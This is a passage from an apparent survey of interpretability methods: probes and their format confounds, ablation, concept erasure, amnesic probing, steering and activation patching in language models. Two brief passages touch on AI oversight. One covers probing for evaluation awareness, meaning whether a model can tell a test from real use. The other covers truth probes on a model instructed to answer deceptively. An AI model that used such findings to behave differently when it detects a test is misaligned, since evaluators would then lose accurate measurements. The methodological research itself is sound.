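The three benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, subject matter and layout. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions with four options, while each αNLI item gives two possible explanations for a pair of observations. A probe could score 100% by detecting which benchmark an item comes from, so the perfect score is no evidence that the model represents types of reasoning.

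Sahoo and colleagues went further and concluded that format accounts for all of the separation. Their main evidence is a regression that predicted each activation from the question's source benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction from the activation and trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing would score 33.3%.

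The trouble is that the source benchmark is the label. Every LogiQA question counts as deductive and every deductive question comes from LogiQA, so regressing out the source also regresses out the reasoning type. If we use the source alone, the regression predicts the average activation for that source, and the remainder is

$$r_i = h_i - \bar{h}_{\text{source}(i)}$$

The average of $r$ is now zero for each of the three types. Consider a linear probe with all its weights at zero, which gives every type a probability of one third. The slope of its training loss with respect to the weights for type $k$ is

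$$\sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{3} - \mathbb{1}[z_i = k]\right) r_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_i r_i - \sum_{i:\, z_i = k} r_i = 0$$

where $\mathbb{1}[z_i = k]$ is 1 if question $i$ is of type $k$ and 0 otherwise. This loss has no local minima besides the global one, so a slope of zero means that the probe cannot do better than ignore the activations. Adding the other two features doesn't change this. The form of regression that Sahoo and colleagues used shrinks its predictions slightly, and they tested the probe on held-out questions, so the result can stray a little from one third.

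The regression would have reduced accuracy to chance even if Qwen3-14B had a perfect internal marker for deduction. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the regression may remove "genuine signal", and they leave a version without the source feature to future work. Their design cannot separate format from reasoning type, which is a good reason to reject the original inference from 100% accuracy but does not show that format explains everything.

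*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) handles the same situation better. For one of its targets, the category of a question is identical to the label, so the paper leaves out the baseline that uses category, which scores a meaningless 100%. For another target, whether the model answers correctly, category is a fair baseline because accuracy ranges from 62.2% in the easiest category to 19.5% in the hardest. On that target, a probe on the activations beat the best baseline built from prompt features by 2.4 points, which is within the noise.

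The other evidence from Qwen3-14B is weak. A classifier given only the number of options reportedly scored 33.3%, but a rule that labels every two-option question abductive and all the others deductive would get two thirds right. Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three reasoning types and assigned each answer to the closest one. This matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, which they took as a sign that the model uses one largely uniform strategy. With hundreds of answers, however, nine points above chance is too large a difference to attribute to sampling error, and nobody had checked that the measure could recognise the three types in text where they clearly differ.

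Their steering test measured whether the separation affects the model's behaviour. They took the difference between the average activations of two types and added it at layer 32 while the model worked on questions it had previously got wrong. The model then got 40.0% of them right, against an average of 31.7% with 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. But the test used at most 15 questions. With all 15, 40.0% is six correct answers and 31.7% is just under five. A difference of about one question can't show that the direction matters, and a test this small could easily miss a real effect.

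### Crossing format with reasoning type

A better design would break the link between format and label before training the probe. For example, all three types of question can be written from the same three statements: every key on the red ring is brass (a rule), this key is from the red ring (a case), and this key is brass (a result).

| Reasoning type | Given | To be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | Rule and case | Result |
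| Inductive | Several cases with their results | Rule |
| Abductive | Rule and result | Case |

The researcher would write equal numbers of the three types of question in every format, such as two options, four options and none, and use the same topics throughout. Format would then carry no information about the type. It would also be safe to regress format out, because subtracting each format's average would leave the differences between types intact. Training the probe on two formats and testing it on the third would show whether it had learned something more general. Some surface differences would remain, because only inductive questions ask for a general statement. The wording would need to vary too, or the probe could identify inductive questions from the word "every" in the options.

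*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how much a probe's results can change when the property is crossed with format. The property is whether a prompt is a test of the model or a request from a real user. Earlier studies had trained probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova added the two missing combinations: conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark, and user requests that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as benchmark-style questions. The table shows how often linear probes on layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each group as a test.

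| Prompts | Probe trained on the two usual groups (%) | Probe trained on all four groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Tests in conversational format | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| User requests in conversational format | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first probe had learned to recognise little besides benchmark formatting. The second is right nearly every time, but each group of prompts comes from its own source. All the conversational tests are from one dataset, and all the reformatted requests have passed through DeepSeek-V3. A probe that recognised the sources could produce the same figures, so a convincing test would need prompts from sources not used to train the probe.

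Even in a flawless crossed design, a probe that predicts the label "deductive" shows only that the model's activations encode the kind of question it received, because the label describes the question. The model might still answer all three kinds of question by the same route. Studies of latent reasoning, which look for unstated intermediate steps in the activations, need matched controls for similar reasons.

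### When a probe beats the model's own answer

Sometimes a probe finds the correct answer in the activations while the model gives a wrong one. One possible explanation is that the model represented the answer but failed to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer picked the right value in 73.9% of the trials in which the model had picked a wrong one, and offers this as support for a "present but not used" hypothesis. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures the gap on questions about which of two things causes the other by subtracting the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no answers from the accuracy of a probe. It also requires the probe's answer to flip when the causal direction in the prompt flips, which guards against some confounds.

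In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) explain why a gap between what a probe can decode and what a model outputs need not reveal unused information. Their models read a list that assigns a task to each of several names, then some distracting text, and then have to say which task belongs to one of the names. In one experiment on the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a probe found the right task in 95.3% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing at random among the six tasks in the prompt.

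Let $R$ be the activation just before the model computes its output scores, $S$ the scores of the candidate answers, and $\hat{Z}$ the candidate with the highest score. The model computes $S$ from $R$, and $\hat{Z}$ from $S$. Information about the correct answer $Z$ can get lost at either step but cannot be gained, so the remaining uncertainty can only grow:

$$H(Z \mid R) \leq H(Z \mid S) \leq H(Z \mid \hat{Z})$$

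Comparing a probe on $R$ with the model's answer $\hat{Z}$ captures the combined loss from both steps. All of that loss may occur in the second step, where the model reduces a set of scores to a single answer.

Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small example. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the representation be $R = Z$, and let the scores for answers 0 and 1 be $S = (0, Z - 2)$. The second score is −2 when $Z$ is 0 and −1 when $Z$ is 1, so the model always picks the first answer and is right only half of the time, while a probe on $R$ is always right. But $Z$ can also be read from the second score, and adding 1.5 to that score would correct every error. The model's threshold is badly placed, and training a probe on labelled examples can set a better one.

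The fair comparison is therefore between a decoder trained on the final activation $R$ and one trained on the scores $S$, using the same trials. Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison on the 193 errors that the fully trained Pythia-1.4B made with a new prompt template. The decoders' losses differed by 0.007 in favour of the scores, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. This doesn't support the idea that the final activation holds extra information, but it isn't strong evidence against it. The decoders had only 20 training examples per class and were right 14.0% and 18.1% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the six tasks, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference. In a separate test, in which six models tracked the value of a variable through a Python program, the probe never outperformed a readout of the model's own scores.

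A probe's apparent advantage over a model's own answers also depends on how researchers obtain those answers. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers and used it as a probe direction in 12 models. They compared the probe with the models on three multiple-choice benchmarks of factual knowledge. When they scored the models by the probability assigned to the text of each answer, the probe beat the models in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When the models could choose a letter instead, the best letter-choice method beat the probe in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 points.

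The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, where the direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. Most of that advantage seems to come from the answers alone. A direction computed without the questions kept 96% of the accuracy, so the probe was largely detecting whether a statement sounded true.

A probe for correctness also doesn't necessarily read anything private to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the activations for a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On the standard evaluation, classifiers that used another model's activations did about as well as those that used the model's own. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong.

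Activations sometimes add to what the output reveals. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that combining activations with information from the output improved error detection in both models and on both tasks, though AUROC rose by only 0.0016 to 0.0596. He and colleagues found that, during training, a probe could decode subject number in Pythia-6.9B before the model's choice of verb reflected it. A model produces "is" or "are" by comparing two scores, which amounts to reading the final activation along one direction. Early in training, subject number lay along a different direction. In Pythia-1B after 1,000 training steps, replacing the output weights with those from the end of training raised accuracy on agreement from 80.0% to 92.5%, although the size of this gain depended on how the researchers aligned the two sets of weights.

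Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to push the model towards the probe's answer whenever the two disagreed, by adding a vector to the activation that pointed from the model's choice to the probe's. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random vector of the same size corrected 21. The later layers can clearly respond to that direction, but as Ravulapalli and Chadha caution, this does not mean that those layers rely on it in an ordinary run. In the two-number model, $z$ and $u$ agreed on 90% of the sentences, so a probe for $z$ trained on limited data might put some weight on $u$ as well. Adding that probe's direction to the activation would then change $u$, and therefore the output, even though the model never uses $z$.

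## Removing or shifting a property inside the model

In the two-number model, an experimenter can set $z$ and leave $u$ unchanged because we know which number is which. Nobody has labelled the directions in a real model's activations, so researchers have to decide which part of an activation to change and what to replace it with. Both choices affect what the result means.

### Ablating a component

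The simplest intervention disables a whole component, such as an attention head. The experimenter replaces its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, then measures how much worse the model becomes. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another input chosen at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, added optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

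$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(x, a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_A(x, a)$ is its output with component $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of $M_A(x, a)$ measured against $M(x)$.

Each of the four methods removes all the information the component carried about the input, but they can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose half of the subjects are plural, and a head outputs 11 for plural subjects and 9 for singular ones. Later layers give the plural verb a probability of $\sigma(3(a - 10))$, where $a$ is the head's output.

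| Value of the head's output | Average loss on the verb (bits) |
|---|---|
| Normal (9 or 11, as appropriate) | 0.07 |
| Mean, here also the optimal value (10) | 1.00 |
| Resampled (9 or 11 at random) | 2.23 |
| Zero | 21.64 |

Replacing the head's output with its mean leaves the model at chance between singular and plural, a loss of exactly the 1 bit of information the head carried. With a resampled value, the model is wrong with high confidence half of the time. Replacing the output with zero pushes later layers very strongly toward a singular subject, because zero lies far below both normal values.

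Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant also carries no information about the input. They measured both effects in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to someone, so the next word should be "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the importance that the older methods assigned to a typical component therefore came from spoofing.

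The replacement value also determines which information the ablation removes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the chosen inputs. If every MoNLI example in the mean contains "not", the mean still encodes that "not" is present, and the experiment tests only what else the head contributes. Averaging over plain and negated examples would also test whether the head contributes the information that "not" is present.

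Ablation tests a whole component, such as an attention head, which can carry several properties. Later layers may also compensate for the missing head. Testing a single property requires an intervention that removes it from the activation and leaves the rest intact.

### Erasing a property

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced the best-known method of erasure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a linear probe with direction $w$ and projects that direction out of every activation:

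$$P_w h = \left(I - \frac{w w^\top}{\|w\|^2}\right) h$$

The result has no component along $w$, so the probe gives the same answer for every input. For a property with several values, the projection $P_{N(W)}$ removes every direction in the probe's weight matrix $W$. The researcher then trains a new probe on the projected activations, projects out its directions too, and continues until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common value. The complete edit is

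$$P = P_{N(W_m)} \cdots P_{N(W_1)} P_{N(W_0)}$$

Projecting out a single probe's direction rarely removes a property completely. For example, let $Z$ be 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and let the activation be $h = (Z + \varepsilon_1, Z + \varepsilon_2)$, where the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best linear probe gives the less noisy first number four times as much weight and is right 86.8% of the time. After we project out its direction, (4, 1), a new probe can still be right 64.5% of the time. Projecting out the new probe's direction as well removes the only dimension left, which erases everything else the activation encoded along with the property.

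After the regression by Sahoo and colleagues, all three reasoning types had the same average activation, so a linear probe could do no better than a constant guess. Removing a single direction would have been enough to get this result. *LEACE* (2023) proves that equal averages have this effect for every convex loss, including cross-entropy, and that if the averages differ, some linear probe has a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant guess.

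To erase a two-valued property, we therefore need to remove only the difference between the two averages, which lies along (1, 1) in the example. A method called mean projection does this directly. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the smallest edit of this kind:

$$r(h) = h - S^{+}\, \Pi\, S\, (h - \mathbb{E}[h])$$

The matrix $S$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $\Pi$ picks out the directions that covary with the property, and $S^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. In the example, the average squared change to the activation is 7.0 for nullspace projection, 4.5 for mean projection and 3.6 for LEACE. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while nullspace projection removed 360 in 20 rounds and still left a probe able to predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

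The guarantee has limits even for linear readouts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when its averages for the two classes are equal. For example, suppose a score is always 0 for singular subjects, but is −1 for 90% of plural subjects and 9 for the other 10%. Both averages are 0, but a singular example scores higher than a plural one 90% of the time.

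LEACE can also leave non-linear information intact. In the earlier example, BERT stores the lexical relation along one direction and the presence of "not" along another. "Entailment" and "neutral" then have the same average activation, so LEACE would change nothing. A small MLP can still predict the label perfectly, and the model's later layers could too.

### Amnesic probing

Erasing a property tests whether the model uses it if the researcher then lets the model continue from the edited activation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used nullspace projection to erase six grammatical properties, one at a time, from BERT's final-layer activations. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, BERT's accuracy before erasure was about 94% because the input included the word it had to predict.

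A drop in accuracy could come from general damage to the activation, so the researchers added two controls. One removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. The other restored the property by attaching a learned vector for its correct value to the erased activation and retraining the output layer.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) | After restoration (%) |
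|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency role | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named-entity type | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Start of phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Erasing coarse part of speech, such as noun or verb, lowered BERT's word accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while erasing random directions lowered it by only 4.5 points. When the researchers hid the target word and repeated the test, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. There are few conjunctions, so it makes sense that BERT would depend on part of speech more to predict them than to predict nouns.

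Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. Probes found them with 83 to 85% accuracy, against about 59% for guessing, but erasing them did not reduce word accuracy when the target word was visible. In that case, the output did not need this decodable property at the tested site. When the target word was hidden, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.19%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from erasing random directions.

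Elazar and colleagues also reported no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction (a rank correlation of 0.085, p = 0.871). With only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test was unlikely to detect anything but a very strong correlation.

The dependency result is uninformative for another reason. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 random directions leaves only 30. That would erase almost any information, and the random control fell to 12.31%. The 738 directions that the probes found may overlap and so remove fewer dimensions. In the hidden-word test, the count for the same property was 820, which exceeds the 768 dimensions available, so some of those directions must overlap.

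The restoration control inflates scores, because the retrained output layer can learn to use the supplied labels in ways that BERT never did. Retraining with the labels adds 3 to 4 points even without any erasure, which explains the restored scores above 94%.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with more precise erasers. The table shows BERT's word accuracy, which was again 94.12% before erasure.

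| Erased property | Nullspace projection (%) | Its random control (%) | LEACE (%) | Its random control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency role | 8.74 | 4.67 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

With nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. Targeted erasure with LEACE always did more damage than random erasure, which supports the claim that BERT uses all three. But erasing coarse part of speech with LEACE lowered performance by 3.9 points, compared with 32.2 in the original experiment. Much of the original drop probably came from other information that nullspace projection removed, although its larger edit may also have removed non-linear traces of part of speech that LEACE leaves behind.

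Erasing random directions is a weak control when the eraser removes so few dimensions. Twelve random directions out of 768 carry on average 1.6% of an activation's variance, and the directions that separate nouns from verbs may carry far more. A stricter control would change the activation by the same amount as the original erasure, or erase another property that is equally decodable.

After a property is erased at one layer, later layers can recompute it from other positions. *LEACE* therefore erases the property at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier ones have already changed. Removing part of speech this way raised the loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure had no effect. In Pythia 12B the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Missing information can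 at worst reduce a good predictor to those frequencies, so some of the damage to Pythia must be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

### Erasing what the property correlates with

Even precise erasure can give misleading results if the property correlates with something else that the model uses. In the earlier example, the activation is $h = (z, u)$ and the model outputs $u$. If $z$ and $u agree on 90% of sentences, nullspace projection first removes $z$. A new probe then predicts $z$ from $u$ with 90% accuracy, so the next round removes $u$ as well. The model's output falls to chance, and someone running an amnesic probing experiment would wrongly conclude that the model used $z$.

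Neither control reliably catches this error. In a larger activation, removing random directions would mostly leave $u$ intact and do little damage. Restoring the correct value of $z$ would let a retrained output layer match $u$ on 90% of sentences, which would look like a successful restoration. LEACE has a milder form of the same problem. It replaces $u$ with $u - 0.8(z - 0.5)$, which makes the output depend on $z$ when it did not before. No eraser can avoid changing $u$ on this dataset, because $u$ predicts $z$.

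*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that an accurate probe can still rely on features that are only correlated with the property. The paper considers probes that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Even if the property's own features classify every example correctly, such a probe gives weight to a correlated feature when that feature helps with the examples closest to the boundary. Projecting out the probe's direction then mixes the property's own features with the correlated one.

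One test of nullspace projection used classifiers that could not have learned to use a given property, because it had the same value in every training example. One classifier decided whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words like "never" and "nobody". Erasing that property should have made no difference, but nullspace projection eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure.

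Stopping the erasure earlier did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect number words and then erased sentence length, which agreed with the correct label in 80% of examples. The erasure made the classifier depend on sentence length. By the time accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

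In the two-number model, fitting the eraser on sentences where $z$ and $u$ agree only half the time solves this problem. LEACE then changes $z$ and leaves $u$ alone. For a real model, the researcher needs to know what the correlated property is and have enough examples that break the correlation.

### Steering

Steering changes the value of a property instead of removing it. The experimenter adds a vector to the activation,

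$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ may be a probe's direction or the difference between the average activations for two values. The number α sets the strength. If a linear probe's score is $w^\top h + b$, choosing $v = w$ and $\alpha = -2(w^\top h + b)/\|w\|^2$ reverses the score exactly, so the probe becomes equally confident of the opposite value.

Shifting a property allows a more specific prediction than erasing it. If a model uses the subject's number to choose a verb, changing its internal representation of that number from singular to plural should make it switch from "is" to "are", whereas general damage would make it worse at predicting both verbs.

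An early successful intervention used Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input was only a list of moves, but non-linear probes could decode what occupied each square from its activations. When the researchers adjusted the activations until the probes decoded a different board, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board. This worked even for positions that cannot arise in a real game. In 2023 Neel Nanda found that linear probes also work if they label each piece as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white. He could change the predicted moves simply by adding those probes' directions to the activations.

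Steering has been less dependable in general-purpose models. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of finding a direction in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. Success varied across features and models. For simple topics, directions taken from the models' own output weights worked better than probes, perhaps because the probes had learned spurious correlations. Interventions also often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt gave better results. A large α can push activations outside their normal range, in which case the output is weak evidence of how the model ordinarily works.

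### Separating what the probe reads from what the model uses

A probe's direction may combine information that affects the output with information that does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the two with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary:

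$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength on the current input.

The probe was a single direction in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that distinguished true statements from false ones. Tiwari and colleagues instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, $|w^\top d_i|$, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in the feature. The top 16 features in the two rankings had only 2 in common, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for longer lists. They then subtracted sets of features from the activation and counted how many answers flipped.

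| Removed from layer 20 | Answers that flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features chosen by both alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6 |
| 16 features shared by the two rankings | 12.1 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| 16 features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe flipped half as many answers as removing the shared ones, although it changed the activation more (13.9% of its length against 5.7%) and shifted the probe's score about three times as much. Removing the shared set of 54 features flipped 26.9% of answers. A probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to the features behind its effect on the output. Probes can still help find them, because a set chosen by both alignment with the probe and how strongly each feature fires had nearly the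 full effect of the probe's direction.

The difference between shared and probe-only features shrank on held-out statements, to 12.2% against 8.5%, and the study covers only one layer of one model. It is also unclear what the shared features represent. In a test on 800 statements, the model initially answered "True" to 710, and 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False". Features that favour the word "True" would produce the same pattern as features that represent truth. Having the model answer with words other than "True" and "False" would help to distinguish these explanations.

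### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

An ideal intervention fully changes the target property and changes nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) score interventions on these two requirements, which they call completeness and selectivity. Their selectivity differs from Hewitt and Liang's control-task measure of the same name.

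Both scores rely on validation probes, which the researchers train on separate data and use only to check the edited activation. Let $q(Z \mid h')$ be the validation probe's probabilities for the target property after the edit. Completeness measures how close they come to a target distribution $p^*$:

$$C = 1 - \delta\big(q(Z \mid h'),\, p^*\big)$$

The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the validation probe's probabilities and the target probabilities. For an edit from singular to plural, the target is 100% plural, so if the probe gives "plural" 90%, completeness is 0.9. For erasure, the target gives every value the same probability, and multiplying the distance by $k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of values, lets the score range from 0 to 1.

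Selectivity compares a different property, $Z'$, before and after the edit:

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\delta\big(q(Z' \mid h'),\, q(Z' \mid h)\big)$$

where $m$ is the largest distance possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, $R = 2CS/(C+S)$. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but very low completeness, and the harmonic mean gives it a low score.

Canby and colleagues tested six interventions on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was that of the noun nearest the verb ("keys"). They trained the validation probes on data in which these two properties were independent. The table gives each method's scores in the final layer at its most reliable setting.

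| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows a non-linear probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Follows a non-linear probe's gradient | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Follows a non-linear probe's gradient | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases linear probes' directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
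| RLACE | Erases a small subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Making an intervention stronger generally raised completeness but lowered selectivity. The gradient-based edits were the most reliable method in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode the relevant information less linearly in its earlier layers.

AlterRep and INLP used the same linear probes, so the gap between them comes from shifting the property instead of erasing it. Canby and colleagues conclude that shifting is the better test. Sentences with plural subjects are ordinary, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so the validation probes were not trained on anything like an activation with number erased.

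For the same reason, INLP's low completeness does not show that information about subject number survived. A completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still assigned a probability of about 83% on average to either singular or plural. If it assigned 83% to "singular" after every erasure, its output would not depend on the original subject's number, but completeness would still be about 0.33. A better check would be to train a new probe on the erased activations and see whether it can recover subject number.

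The more reliable interventions also tended to change BERT's choice of verb more. This is expected if BERT uses subject number, but it can't independently validate the reliability score, because the interventions are supposed to test whether BERT uses subject number.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Their own method, HDMI, needs no probe to make its edit. It repeatedly moves the activation in the direction that raises the score of the desired verb relative to the current one:

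$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \nabla_h \big(\phi_{\text{are}} - \phi_{\text{is}}\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the model's score for a word. On subject-verb agreement in natural sentences, HDMI had a reliability of 0.87 in Llama and 0.89 in Pythia. AlterRep scored 0.77 and 0.49, and FGSM 0.42 and 0.61, so a method's reliability in one model is a poor guide to its reliability in another.

HDMI is less useful for finding out whether a model uses a property. Its edit is designed to change the verb, so a changed verb is no evidence that Llama relied on subject number. Its completeness of 0.94 in Llama shows that changing the final activation to favour the other verb also changes the subject number that a probe predicts. This is unsurprising, because a probe on the final layer could predict subject number from the model's preference for one verb over the other.

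## Activation patching: copying activations between inputs

Erasure and steering insert values that a researcher has constructed and that the model might never compute on real text. Activation patching instead copies the replacement from the same model's run on a similar prompt. Researchers don't need to train a probe or choose a direction, except in variants that copy only a subspace. The method is now standard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that uses patching to score all entries in both its tracks, one on finding the components that produce a behaviour and the other on finding the component that carries a given variable.

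### Three runs and a recovery score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the procedure into three runs. Its example uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted prompt.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records its output.
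3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the saved one. Everything after it computes as usual.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the patched activation carried information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum, and later layers responded to it. The researcher repeats the third run for each site of interest. The two prompts normally need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

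Most patches change the scores without changing the answer, so researchers usually measure the logit difference, the score of the clean answer minus the score of the corrupted one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

They then express the patch's effect as a fraction of the gap between the first two runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

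Suppose, as a made-up example, that the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The recovery is (2 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 0.71. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it restored the full clean logit difference. Scores from different sites can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. For example, restoring the landmark's tokens before the first layer always gives 1, and so does restoring the last token's activation after the final layer.

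Sites between these two trivial ones often have low scores. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) measured recovery with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of two scores. Patching filler tokens and a question span together recovered 16.2% of the shift between two prompts in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19.3% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The rest of the shift might pass through other tokens, or the patched activations might have their full effect only in combination with others.

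### Restoring and corrupting

The three runs above restore a clean activation in a corrupted run. A researcher can also insert a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the clean answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary for that answer.

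Suppose components A and B feed a component C. A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model gives the clean answer when C outputs 1.

| What C computes | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | C stays at 0 | C falls to 0 |
| A OR B | C rises to 1 | C stays at 1 |

With the AND gate, A is necessary but not sufficient, so restoring one component at a time would miss both A and B. With the OR gate, A is sufficient but not necessary, so corrupting one component at a time would miss both.

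Restoring can also make a route look shorter than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already reflects every earlier step. Corrupting finds the neuron, the head and both word embeddings.

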